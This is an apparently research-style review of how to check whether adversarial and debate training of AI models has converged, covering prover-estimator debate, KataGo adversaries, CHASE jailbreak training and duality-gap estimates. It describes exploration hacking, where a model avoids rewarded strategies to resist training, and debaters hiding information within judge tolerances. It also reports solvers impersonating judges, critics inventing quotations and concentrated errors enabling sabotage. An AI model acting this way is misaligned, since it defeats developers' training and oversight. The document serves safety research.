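| Exploration hacking has not occurred | Exploration guarantees | A robust way to obtain them |

Diminishing returns are weak evidence for the second part and almost no evidence for the third. In the game (x − y)² described earlier, training flattens out at a point where the model's worst-case loss is as high as it can be. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent could get stuck this way and that they have no good evidence against it. They set aside gradient hacking, in which a model uses knowledge of its own training to steer its weight updates, by assuming that the agent is not extremely superhuman.

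### Exploration hacking and exploration guarantees

Exploration hacking is a convergence failure that the model itself causes. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour the model tries, so a model can preserve its current behaviour by avoiding strategies that would earn more reward. For instance, a debater might hide a strong counterargument from humans by never using it.

Such a run can appear to have converged. Suppose a debater wins half of its debates but could win all of them with an argument that it uses with probability p. The slope of its expected reward with respect to the log-odds of using the argument is 0.5p(1 − p). If p is one in a million, the slope is 250,000 times smaller than at p = 0.5, and there is a 90% chance that the argument never appears in 100,000 debates. A developer would see the weights barely move and further training bring almost no improvement, as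 they would at an equilibrium.

Language models can resist reinforcement learning if someone trains them to. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to underperform in specific ways. The models then resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while keeping their performance on related tasks. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training, and did so more often when they picked up that information indirectly from the environment. None of these results shows that a model has resisted training without first being taught how.

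An exploration guarantee is evidence that a model is not passing up high reward from strategies it has not tried. Buhl and colleagues propose several possible sources of such evidence:

- A second model could learn to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Developers could take the best of many samples from a trusted model, which gives a lower bound on what the trained model should have discovered.
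- Interpretability methods could estimate whether training stopped at an equilibrium or because exploration failed.
- Small perturbations of the training data could reveal examples that would change the reward unusually strongly.
- Experiments on models built to hack exploration could show which countermeasures work.

They also suggest training one debater further while the other stays frozen, a measurement that the next section covers.

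Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to get robust guarantees, and they expect to need new methods that look inside the model. They are still optimistic, partly because the problem is well defined. A developer only has to decide whether the model is forgoing substantial reward, not what counts as scheming. This helps only if the reward is sound, since a model that explores thoroughly will also find the judge's weaknesses.

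### Prover-estimator debate

The safety case also needs a game in which honest debaters win. Earlier protocols had a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a very large number is prime. Both debaters can quickly test that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest opponent doesn't know which one to attack.

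In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues first released in June 2025, the prover answers the question and breaks its answer into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, does not have to know whether the subclaims are true and only gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. A human judges the last subclaim. The prover gains the size of the estimator's error if it named the direction correctly, and loses that amount otherwise. The error is measured against the human's verdict at the last level and against the estimator's newer probabilities at the intermediate levels.

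In the example, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If the human could check the chosen range directly and the prover bet that it was empty, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 one time out of ten, for an average gain of zero.

An estimator can defeat an honest prover's delicate argument by slightly lowering the probability it assigns to each part. The protocol therefore works only for "stable" arguments, meaning those in which small changes in the evidence cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. This sense of "stable" is unrelated to training stability. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρδ of being wrong.

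Suppose two thirds of studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one wrong supporting study is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 50. When no stable breakdown is available, the protocol rejects even correct arguments, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

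The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader. The proof constructs an estimator for a prover that is already fixed, so the estimator has to move second. For a breakdown with d levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if:

- the prover could answer every subclaim correctly, on all but a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions;
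- the breakdown is ρ-stable, with the same share of exceptions;
- each player is within α of its best payoff in the Stackelberg game, where α is less than ε/ρ^(d+1).

Of the 5ε, 2ε comes from the exceptions, ε from the limit on the estimator's computation, and 2ε from the players' distance from equilibrium.

To guarantee 99% correct answers, ε must be 0.002. The condition on α is far stricter. With ρ = 4 and five levels (d = 5), ρ^(d+1) is 4,096, so each player must be within about 0.0000005 of its best payoff, on a scale from −1 to 1. The assumptions about the questions can fail on at most about one question in two million.

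The theorem also doesn't show how training would find the estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable one exists by using a hypothetical form of gradient descent that uses the correct answer at every step, which they say nobody could run. The result therefore supports the first row of the table but not the third. In practice, they recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always learns against something close to a best response.

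Another reason for caution is that the main theorem contained an error in an earlier preprint, which defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects the error by using each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong instead.

### Reading success from the prover's payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a developer can tell whether training has succeeded by looking at the prover's average payoff. On questions that meet the assumptions, an honest prover can secure at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator. Against a sufficiently good estimator, a prover that is often wrong earns less. If the estimator is within α of its best response, their bound rearranges to

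share of correct answers ≥ ρ^(d+1) × (prover's payoff) − 2ε.

With the numbers above, a payoff of 1/4,096 would imply that at least 99.6% of answers are correct. The implication holds even if the prover has not converged, so part of the equilibrium claim becomes an opponent claim about the estimator.

A weak estimator also gives the prover a high payoff. If the estimator falls just 0.001 short of its best response, the bound drops below zero and guarantees nothing. The payoff is also hard to measure precisely enough, because going from 99% to 100% correct answers changes it by only 0.0000024. If payoffs vary between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, a developer would need about 1.7 billion debates to get the standard error that low.

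### Making honesty a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator in prover-estimator debate with an opponent that has two options. It can win by showing that the breakdown into subclaims is too sensitive to errors, or it can pick a subclaim to continue with. If two thirds of the studies supposedly support the drug, but the conclusion that most of them do is false, then at least a quarter of the claims about those supporting studies are false. An opponent that picks one of these claims at random finds a false one at least a quarter of the time.

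With ρ = 4 and five levels, a single debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/1,024, and about 4,700 debates catch it with 99% probability. If every claim breaks down into 99 studies at each of the five levels, checking every branch would take 9.5 billion judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

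In this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy on each question, meaning it is best for each player whatever the other does. Li and colleagues write that training for such a solution is much more stable than training for a Stackelberg equilibrium, though they report no training experiments. The claim is plausible because neither player has to adapt to the other's changing strategy. The opponent's honest strategy is also an explicit sampling rule, which a developer could in principle program instead of training. But the prover still has to learn, and it could hack its exploration.

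### What happened when developers trained debaters

The closest test of convergence so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with a weaker, frozen model as judge. The trained model played both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on whether the solver's answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

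Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its accuracy was falling. With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak. A developer who has no correct answers to check against cannot tell when to stop training, so a run whose accuracy stays steady is much safer to use.

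Kenton and colleagues tested whether the players had stopped learning by matching each solver and critic against opponents saved slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the solver for about 40%. After that, win rates were fairly steady, with no clear cycles. This is better evidence of convergence than a flat reward curve, but only of convergence to a local equilibrium, because opponents from nearby checkpoints use similar strategies.

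The plateau also seems not to have been the equilibrium the safety case needs. The critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but by late training it rarely conceded, because it was rewarded only for persuading the judge that the solver was wrong. With a weaker judge, it often invented quotations. In a separate experiment with correct labels, the same model learned to classify solutions accurately, so lack of ability does not explain the critic's early plateau. Training it to persuade the judge of the truth was slow, which suggests that the judge was part of the problem.

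To stabilize training, Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value and kept critiques between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. They think fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training. Better convergence would make this problem worse, as it does with a faulty classifier.

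Kenton and colleagues ran a test relevant to exploration hacking, which they call relatively mild, in which they prompted the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to a similar peak. Jang and colleagues observed resistance instead, probably because their models had learned a strategy for avoiding reward, whereas the prompted solver still produced some correct answers for training to reinforce.

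### When the debaters must learn what the judge accepts

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) objects that most theory assumes debaters who already know how the judge decides. In its model, the debaters see only verdicts and never the correct answers. In a small example from the paper, a valid argument forces a correct verdict, but the verdict on an invalid argument depends on the opponent's reply. If the solver starts with a wrong answer and an invalid argument, and the opponent happens to give the reply that supports that answer, the solver wins every round and so never changes its wrong answer.

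This happens a quarter of the time in the example, even though both players are optimal by the usual standard of worst-case loss. The opponent cannot avoid losing to a perfect solver, so all of its strategies are equally good by that standard. Rewarding the opponent for low regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided, removes the problem and cuts the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5.

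In another example, even debaters that minimise regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Judge errors also do more damage than in ordinary online learning. If a problem takes d mistakes to learn with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can add mistakes in proportion to k × d, instead of roughly k. These worst-case constructions show that a winning honest strategy can exist without training ever finding it, but they don't show how large language models will behave.

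### Errors that remain after training

Even if training gets close to equilibrium, some errors remain. In a 2025 post, the UK AI Security Institute, where Buhl and her co-authors worked on the safety case, pointed out that learning theory treats these errors as random, but in the worst case the model chooses where to make them.

Buhl and colleagues reply by restricting the agent to low-stakes work, where a few bad actions cannot do unacceptable harm. They assume that every error is as harmful as possible and argue that successful sabotage would take more errors than the agent can make in one run. Suppose a run has 500 actions, the error rate is 0.2%, and sabotage takes five bad actions. If errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs contain at least five. But a model with the same average error rate could make five errors in every fifth run and none in the others. The argument therefore needs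 a limit on errors within each run, or a sabotage threshold high enough to allow for such concentrated errors.

Online training is meant to keep the error rate from rising. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developer retrains the agent on the results every k steps. If one decision can cost at most c, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is of the order of

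ck√T + ceT,

where e is the error rate at equilibrium. The first term becomes less important over time. With k = 100, and ignoring constants, it averages 0.1c per decision over the first million decisions and 0.01c over the first hundred million. The second term never fades. Online training can therefore hold an error rate that the first two claims have established, but it cannot replace them, and a model that hacked its exploration during the original training could do so again.

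The reply also fails for high-stakes work, where a single error could be catastrophic before any retraining. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating many candidate actions before the agent carries one out, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

A debater that answers correctly can still pursue a hidden aim by choosing among arguments that win equally often, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. They study a protocol in which the debater reports a probability at each step and the judge, if called on, rejects only reports that are too far off. For the least sensitive computations they consider, the tolerance is about 1/600. By adjusting its reports within that margin, a debater can pass on information unrelated to the question, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Further training would not prevent this,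 because the adjustments change neither the verdict nor the reward. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small deviations that persist over many steps, which narrows the margin but gives the judge more work.

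## How to tell whether training has converged

In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, win rates between neighbouring checkpoints stabilised well before training ended, but this was at most evidence of a local equilibrium. Other measurements can provide more information. The easiest use existing records, and the most demanding need new training runs.

### Loss and win-rate curves

Training code normally records each player's loss and win rate, so plotting them costs almost nothing. The plots are good for spotting trouble, since wild swings or one player winning everything usually mean that training has gone wrong. A flat line is much weaker evidence of success, because several situations can produce one:

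- The players have reached an equilibrium.
- Both players are still improving at the same pace, so neither gains on the other.
- Both have stopped learning for some other reason, for example because the attacker no longer samples any attack that works.
- The learning rate has fallen so low that the weights barely move.

Loss curves are especially hard to read in GANs. In *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) point out that the generator and the discriminator can undo each other's progress, so their losses oscillate whether or not the images improve.

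Two checks that need little compute can help explain why the win-rate curve has flattened. The developer can resume training from the last checkpoint for a few hundred steps at an earlier, higher learning rate. If the win rates or the mix of attacks begin to shift, the learning-rate schedule had probably flattened the curve. The developer can also score every checkpoint against a fixed set of opponents not used in training. If both players keep improving against those opponents while the win rate between them stays flat, they are improving together. Neither check can establish that the players have reached an equilibrium, because two players stuck at a bad point would also show no change in either check.

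### The cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix gives the result of every saved attacker against every saved defender. It requires no further training, only enough computation to run the saved checkpoints. Ten checkpoints per side and 500 attempts per pairing make 50,000 attempts in total, and a 5% success rate for a single pairing then has a standard error of about one percentage point.

The table shows attack success in two invented runs, each with three rounds. In every round, the attacker (A) trains first, and then the defender (D) adapts to it.

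| Defender | Run 1: A1 | Run 1: A2 | Run 1: A3 | Run 2: A1 | Run 2: A2 | Run 2: A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 5% | 60% | 20% | 5% | 60% | 75% |
| D2 | 20% | 5% | 60% | 4% | 5% | 55% |
| D3 | 60% | 20% | 5% | 3% | 4% | 5% |

A training curve would contain only the matched pairs on the diagonal. It would be flat at 5% in both runs.

Each column shows one attacker against successive defenders. In run 1, A1's success rises from 5% to 20% and then 60%, so the defender has forgotten how to resist it. Each row shows successive attackers against one defender. Against D1, the attackers' success rises from 5% to 60% and then falls to 20%, so the attacker has also lost some of its skill. The next attacker could do well by returning to A1's methods, and the defender could respond by returning to D1's. Confirming such a cycle would take more rounds. If the cycle is real, A4's column would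 resemble A1's and D4's row would resemble D1's.

Every defender in run 1 has a worst case of 60% against the saved attackers. Picking one of the three defenders at random for each request would lower the worst case to 28%, and this reduction is the advantage of the average iterate over the last one.

Run 2 shows real progress but not convergence. Later defenders resist all the earlier attackers, and later attackers do better against the earlier defenders. But new attackers still succeed 60% and 55% of the time against the defender from the round before, as shown in the cells just to the right of the diagonal. Near an equilibrium, these rates would also be close to 5%.

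*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) gives a matrix of this kind for KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. KataGo trained for nine rounds against adversaries designed to beat it. The order of training matters when reading any such matrix. Here, the defender trained first in each round and the adversary then trained against it, so the adversary wins most matchups between players from the same round.

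The number of "visits" measures how far KataGo searches ahead before each move. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, while adversaries usually beat earlier defenders. Tseng and colleagues say the defenders did not forget how to beat earlier adversaries because their training data still included games from every previous round.

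Three defenders, from rounds five, six and eight, looked unusually robust because their own adversaries rarely beat them. The ninth adversary beat all three, even when they searched deeply. The earlier adversaries had apparently become stuck, which was visible only across the whole row of the matrix. But even the full matrix includes only the opponents that training happened to produce, and the ninth defender had weaknesses that none of its first eight adversaries had exposed.

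### Training a fresh adversary

The fresh-adversary test freezes the finished defender D and trains a new attacker A′ against it. Any attacker's result gives a lower bound:

exploitability(D) ≥ v − V(A′, D).

If a new attacker found the unfamiliar style of prompt that the defender in the earlier example mishandles, that would prove that exploitability is at least 0.3. Retraining a classifier to recover a hidden attribute from a frozen encoder's output is the same test, and so is running a stronger attack on a frozen image classifier.

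The best-known example is an attack on KataGo. KataGo learns by playing against copies of itself, and idealised versions of this procedure provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights. The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. A simple rule against early passing stopped this adversary in all 1,000 test games.

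Wang and colleagues then attacked the patched version and found a different weakness. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting well above human level, and 72% of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million visits. Ordinary ratings would not have revealed this weakness, because the adversary is a poor Go player overall and lost to human amateurs.

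KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a version with just 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues gave the adversary about 50% more training, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so a developer who repeated only the old test would have wrongly considered the problem solved.

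The table gives later results from Tseng and colleagues along with the original attack. Training compute is a share of what the defender used and includes the cost of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. (Wang and colleagues put the original adversary's share at 14%, using a lower estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

| Defender | Defender's visits | Adversary | Adversary's training compute | Adversary's win rate |
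|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | Original ring attack | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift attack | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | New ring attack | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Larger ring attack | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger ring attack | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | New adversary | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Ninth training adversary | 26% | 59% |
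| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ninth training adversary | 26% | 42% |

By May 2024, KataGo had been training on ring positions for about 1.4 years. This training made attacks harder, particularly when KataGo searched deeply, but it never removed the weakness. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer did not help, as another ring attack won 78% of games against the transformer. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program whose only opponent plays exactly as it does may stop exploring and settle in a local equilibrium.

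An attacker's win rate demonstrates exploitability only to the extent that it exceeds 50%, which is the value of Go when the players alternate colours. A 97% win rate therefore demonstrates exploitability of at least 47 points out of a possible 50. The 42% result doesn't establish any exploitability, since a copy of the defender would win half of its games. It is still a bad sign, because an amateur could easily counter the strategy that won those games.

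### What it means when the new adversary fails

A failed attack gives only a weak lower bound on the best possible attacker's success rate, and no upper bound. If a new attacker gets no unsafe answers in 600 independent attempts, its true success rate is probably below 0.5%, but a different attacker might succeed every time.

An adversary's training can plateau at a low win rate even when the defender is still beatable, so a plateau alone can make the defender look stronger than it is. In a test by Tseng and colleagues, the new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits plateaued after 1,401 GPU-days of training, with a win rate of only 4% at 4,096 visits. The ninth training adversary won 59% of games against the same defender at 4,096 visits.

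Several precautions make an attacker's failure more informative. One is to train new attackers from different starting points. The gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, came from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the ring attack, whereas adversaries that started from the finished ring attack found variations on it. Another is to run the same procedure against a model with a known weakness, as a control. If the attacker fails there too, the test was too weak to show anything. Evaluators should also test several levels of attacker and defender compute and report them, since whether an attack is found depends heavily on how thorough the search was.

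The main obstacle to checking for convergence is the compute needed to train adversaries. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. But a new adversary passed a 60% win rate against the final defender at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the undefended KataGo.

Buhl and colleagues propose a version of this test for debate, which freezes the first debater, Alice, and keeps training her opponent, Bob. If Alice's reward does not fall significantly, they count this as evidence that she was not exploration hacking.

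Training only one player further can't show that training has converged. Suppose Alice wins 40% of debates whatever Bob does, but has a better strategy, never used in training, that would win 50% whatever Bob does. More training for Bob leaves her reward at 40%, even though she could win 50%. To find the better strategy, a developer would have to freeze Bob and train a separate model in Alice's place, because Alice herself might continue to avoid it. Bob may also be avoiding his better strategies during training (exploration hacking), particularly if the same network plays both parts. In that case, training him further would not expose Alice's weaknesses.

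### Estimating the duality gap

Freezing each player in turn and training the other gives an estimate of the duality gap. Grnarova and colleagues developed a practical version for GANs. They copy the current generator and discriminator, then train each copy for a fixed number of steps against the frozen original of the other network. With M as the quantity that the discriminator raises and the generator lowers, the estimate is

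M(generator, retrained discriminator) − M(retrained generator, discriminator).

The original training, the search for better opponents and the final measurement each use separate data. Otherwise, a retrained discriminator could seem stronger than it is because it has memorised the images it is scored on.

Both the level and the trend of the estimated gap matter. When a generator of handwritten digits collapsed to producing a single digit and stayed there, the estimate was flat but well above zero. In another experiment, an unregularised GAN's estimated gap fell and stayed low until about 40,000 steps, then rose as the generator collapsed, a sign that training should have stopped earlier. For small image models on CIFAR-10, estimating the gap took 27 seconds, compared with 120 seconds for computing the image-quality score FID.

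Often only one term of the gap matters. The first term above measures how a frozen generator performs against a new discriminator. Grnarova and colleagues found that it tracked FID more reliably than the whole gap did when training was unregularised (correlation 0.88 against 0.32). They suspect that the generator was improving while the discriminator got worse. A developer who ships only a defender needs to know how much an attacker could gain against it. How much the defender could gain against the training attacker shows whether further training could help.

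Searching only the saved checkpoints takes less computation, and the estimated gap can then be read from a cross-play matrix. For the final pair in run 1 above, the attacker could gain 55 points by switching to A1 and the defender could gain nothing, so the estimate is 55 points. For the final pair in run 2, no saved player would do better than the current one, so the estimate is zero. Yet the previous attacker had gained about 50 points in a single round of training, so another round might well produce a similar gain. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) object in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* that the worst opponent may never have appeared during training.

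They also identify a flaw in the version that retrains copies. If training has stopped where both gradients are zero, the copies start there and receive no gradient, so the estimated gap is close to zero even if a better response exists. For example, at (0, 0) in the earlier game (x − y)², the true gap is 1, but the estimated gap is 0 because a copy of the opponent that starts at y = 0 never moves.

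Sidheekh and colleagues fix this by adding a little noise to the copies before retraining them. If the noise moves y to 0.01, each gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies y by 1.2, so y reaches 1 after 26 steps. In their GAN experiments, the two estimates behaved alike when training converged, but the noisy version better distinguished convergence from failure. Noise this small does not reveal a better strategy that is far away, so the estimate can still be near zero at a local equilibrium.

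A gap can also be large when nothing is wrong with the training method. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) argues that both estimates assume convergence to a Nash equilibrium, which may not happen on high-dimensional data, and proposes an alternative measure. A small gap can also accompany a serious failure. The generator that omitted pedestrians from its driving scenes had a gap of 0.007.

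For a large language model, each half of the estimate requires a separate training run, so a developer could compute the estimate at a few checkpoints but not continuously.

### Gradients and eigenvalues

Local tests check whether either player could do better by slightly changing its own weights. At a local Nash equilibrium in the interior of the allowed range, both gradients are zero. Zero gradients are enough to establish such an equilibrium if the minimising player's loss also curves upwards in every direction of its own weights and the maximising player's payoff curves downwards in every direction of its own. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian J show whether simultaneous gradient steps would settle there at a small enough learning rate.

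The gradient takes little compute to estimate but is noisy, so its measured size stays above zero even at an exact equilibrium. One remedy is to compute it on two independent batches and take the dot product of the results. On average, this equals the squared size of the true gradient, because the independent errors cancel.

Curvature costs more. For a network with 8 billion weights, the full matrix of second derivatives has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. A developer can instead measure how the joint update direction v changes after a small step h in some direction d:

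Jd ≈ (v(w + hd) − v(w))/h,

where w stands for both players' weights. This takes two evaluations of both gradients on the same batch. Repeating it many times can find the largest eigenvalues, but the ones that decide whether training circles may be hidden among billions of others. Calculations at low numerical precision make small differences harder to measure.

The results are also easy to misread. In the game (x − y)², both gradients are zero at (0, 0), but the opponent's curvature has the wrong sign, so the curvature test catches a problem that the gradient test misses. In the game −x² + 5xy − y², the origin fails the curvature test for x even though it is a Stackelberg equilibrium, which may be what the developer wants. None of these tests can detect an attack far from the point being tested.

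Language models add another problem, because reinforcement learning estimates gradients from sampled answers. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the start of defender training. The model complied with nearly all the attacks in one part of its training set, so the sampled answers to a prompt usually all scored zero. GRPO therefore had almost no learning signal when the defender was at its worst. Even so, training raised the refusal rate on those attacks from 0% to 48%, because the scores still differed within a few groups of answers.

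### Testing CHASE's convergence claim

CHASE alternates between training an attacking language model and training a defender. The attacker starts without examples of known attack methods and earns reward only if its rewrite of a request gets an answer that is harmful and fulfils the original request. The defender then trains on the successful rewrites, using reinforcement learning followed by supervised training on good refusals.

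Markasserithodi and colleagues ran three rounds and tested each defender with five attack methods from other papers. They used the StrongREJECT score, which is 0 for a refusal and rises towards 1 as a harmful answer becomes more convincing and specific. The attacker's figures in the table are averages over two sets of harmful requests.

| Measure | Original model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
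| Defender's mean score under the five attacks | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
| Reduction from the original model | – | 43.2% | 66.1% | 76.0% |
| CHASE attacker's raw success rate | – | 51% | 62% | 76% |
| Convincingness of its successes (1 to 5) | – | 4.79 | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| CHASE attacker's mean score | – | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The reduction grew by 23 percentage points in round 2 and by 10 in round 3. Markasserithodi and colleagues call this slowdown "the characteristic signature of a converging adversarial game".

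The steps shrink partly because the total reduction cannot exceed 100%. If every round removed 40% of the remaining score, the reduction would grow by 40 points, then 24, then 14, with no slowdown in relative terms. CHASE's rounds removed 43%, 40% and 29% of the remaining score, so there was some real slowing, but only in the last round.

The defender's progress may also have slowed because the attacker got weaker. The defender learns from the attacker's successes, and these became much less convincing. Poorer training examples would slow its progress even if strong attacks still existed. Markasserithodi and colleagues instead attribute the falling quality to a stronger defender. The improvement under the five outside attacks supports this up to a point, because it shows that the defender did get better, but it doesn't show that the attacker stayed strong. MAGIC's attacker lost much of its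 ability even against models it had never trained against.

Markasserithodi and colleagues report neither a cross-play matrix nor a new attacker trained against the final defender. Running all three attackers against the original model would be the easiest way to tell whether the attacker got worse or the defender improved. Because the original model never changes, a third attacker that scored well below the first must have got worse at attacking it. If the third scored as well as the first against the original model but poorly against the final defender, the defender's improvement would be the better explanation.

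A developer could then train a new attacker from the attacker's original weights against the frozen final defender, and run the same training against the original model as a control. Suppose the control reaches a score of about 0.47, as CHASE's first attacker did. If the new attacker also reaches 0.47 against the final defender, training was far from equilibrium. If several new attackers plateau near 0.22, the case for convergence is stronger, though the developer would also need to show that the defender gains little from more training against the frozen third attacker. These runs should take little compute, because CHASE trained its attacker on 1,000 prompts with a single GPU.

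By the published scores on BeaverTails, one of the two request sets, CHASE's attacker was well short of a best response when the changes began to shrink. It scored 0.128 in round 3, while PAIR scored 0.218 against that round's defender and 0.305 against the previous round's. PAIR gets several tries, but CHASE's attacker could have written each of PAIR's final prompts.

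## What can be certified, and how to accept or reject a trained model

Training new attackers against CHASE's defender could prove that the defender is weak, but even if they all failed, a stronger attacker might still succeed, because a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability. To certify that exploitability is below a limit, a developer needs an upper bound, which no opponent can exceed.

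Timbers and colleagues measured how far a trained adversary falls short of a perfect opponent in a poker game with simplified betting. They tested it against players simple enough that their exact exploitability is known. Against a player that always calls, a perfect opponent wins 2.33 big blinds (the standard forced bet) per game. The trained adversary won 1.61, or 69% of that, while an older search method with hand-written poker rules won 2.31. Against a player that acts at random, the trained adversary won 8.71 of a possible 8.80 and the search method won only 5.69. Evaluators should therefore run several kinds of attack and report the most successful result, but in a large game they cannot tell how far that result falls short of a perfect opponent's.

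### Upper bounds from game theory

In a small game, a program can calculate the best response exactly by working through every position. For Leduc poker this takes 30 microseconds, compared with 150 seconds to train an approximate adversary. Timbers and colleagues call the exact calculation barely feasible for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. The no-limit version has about 10¹⁶⁰, far too many for any computer to work through.

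Regret gives an upper bound without a separate search for the best response. Let v̄ be the average payoff over a training run, and let Ā and D̄ be the players' average strategies. The players' average regrets are

attacker's regret = v̄ − min over A′ of V(A′, D̄)

defender's regret = max over D′ of V(Ā, D′) − v̄.

The sum of the two players' average regrets is the duality gap of their averaged strategies. If the attacker's average regret over T rounds is at most 0.01 and the defender's is at most 0.02, the gap is at most 0.03. If the defender's average payoff is 0.10, no attacker can push the averaged defender's payoff below 0.09, and the value of the game is at most 0.12. The defender's exploitability is therefore at most 0.03. The floor of 0.09 depends on the attacker's regret, so certifying the defender requires proof that the attacker's regret was low.

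That proof has to come from a theorem about the learning algorithm. Measuring the regrets directly would require exact best responses to the averaged strategies, and comparing each player with a few saved alternatives gives only a lower bound on regret. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) uses standard algorithms whose total regret grows no faster than √T, so four times as many rounds halve the bound on average regret. Its results cover two-player zero-sum games where neither player forgets what it has observed and the players' strategies form convex sets. The weights of a neural network don't meet the convexity condition.

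The certificate is weaker when players estimate their gradients from samples, as they do in large games. Farina and colleagues add a term to the bound to allow for unlucky samples. If payoffs run from −1 to 1 and the estimates range no more widely than the exact values, this term is about 0.22 after 10,000 rounds at 95% confidence, which raises the bound from 0.03 to 0.25. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take about 4.7 million rounds.

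*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) applies regret minimisation to debate, where there are too many possible arguments to list. It assumes an oracle, a routine that solves optimisation problems over all the arguments. For language models, training another model could only approximate this oracle, which brings back the original problem.

If the developer knows a global equilibrium, the eigenvalue test can show that training converges to it from a nearby start. To bound exploitability, the developer also needs to know how sensitive the payoff is to the defender's weights. If moving those weights by a distance r changes the defender's payoff against any attacker by at most Lr, a defender within r of its equilibrium weights has an exploitability of at most Lr. With L = 5 and r = 0.01, the bound is 0.05. Without a known global equilibrium, the eigenvalue test gives no such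 bound, because a bad local equilibrium can also pass it.

### Proofs about the finished model

Some methods prove a property of the frozen weights, so it doesn't matter whether training converged.

Randomised smoothing replaces an image classifier with a vote. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p above one half, no change smaller than

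σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.58. By comparison, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a size of 1.74, three times the limit.

Smoothing only requires running the network, so it can handle networks too large for other proofs, but it may need thousands of runs per image. The evaluator estimates p from samples, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level. The guarantee also applies to the voting system, not to the original classifier.

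Bound propagation works layer by layer, calculating a range for each neuron that contains its value for every allowed input. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no allowed change to the input can alter the predicted label.

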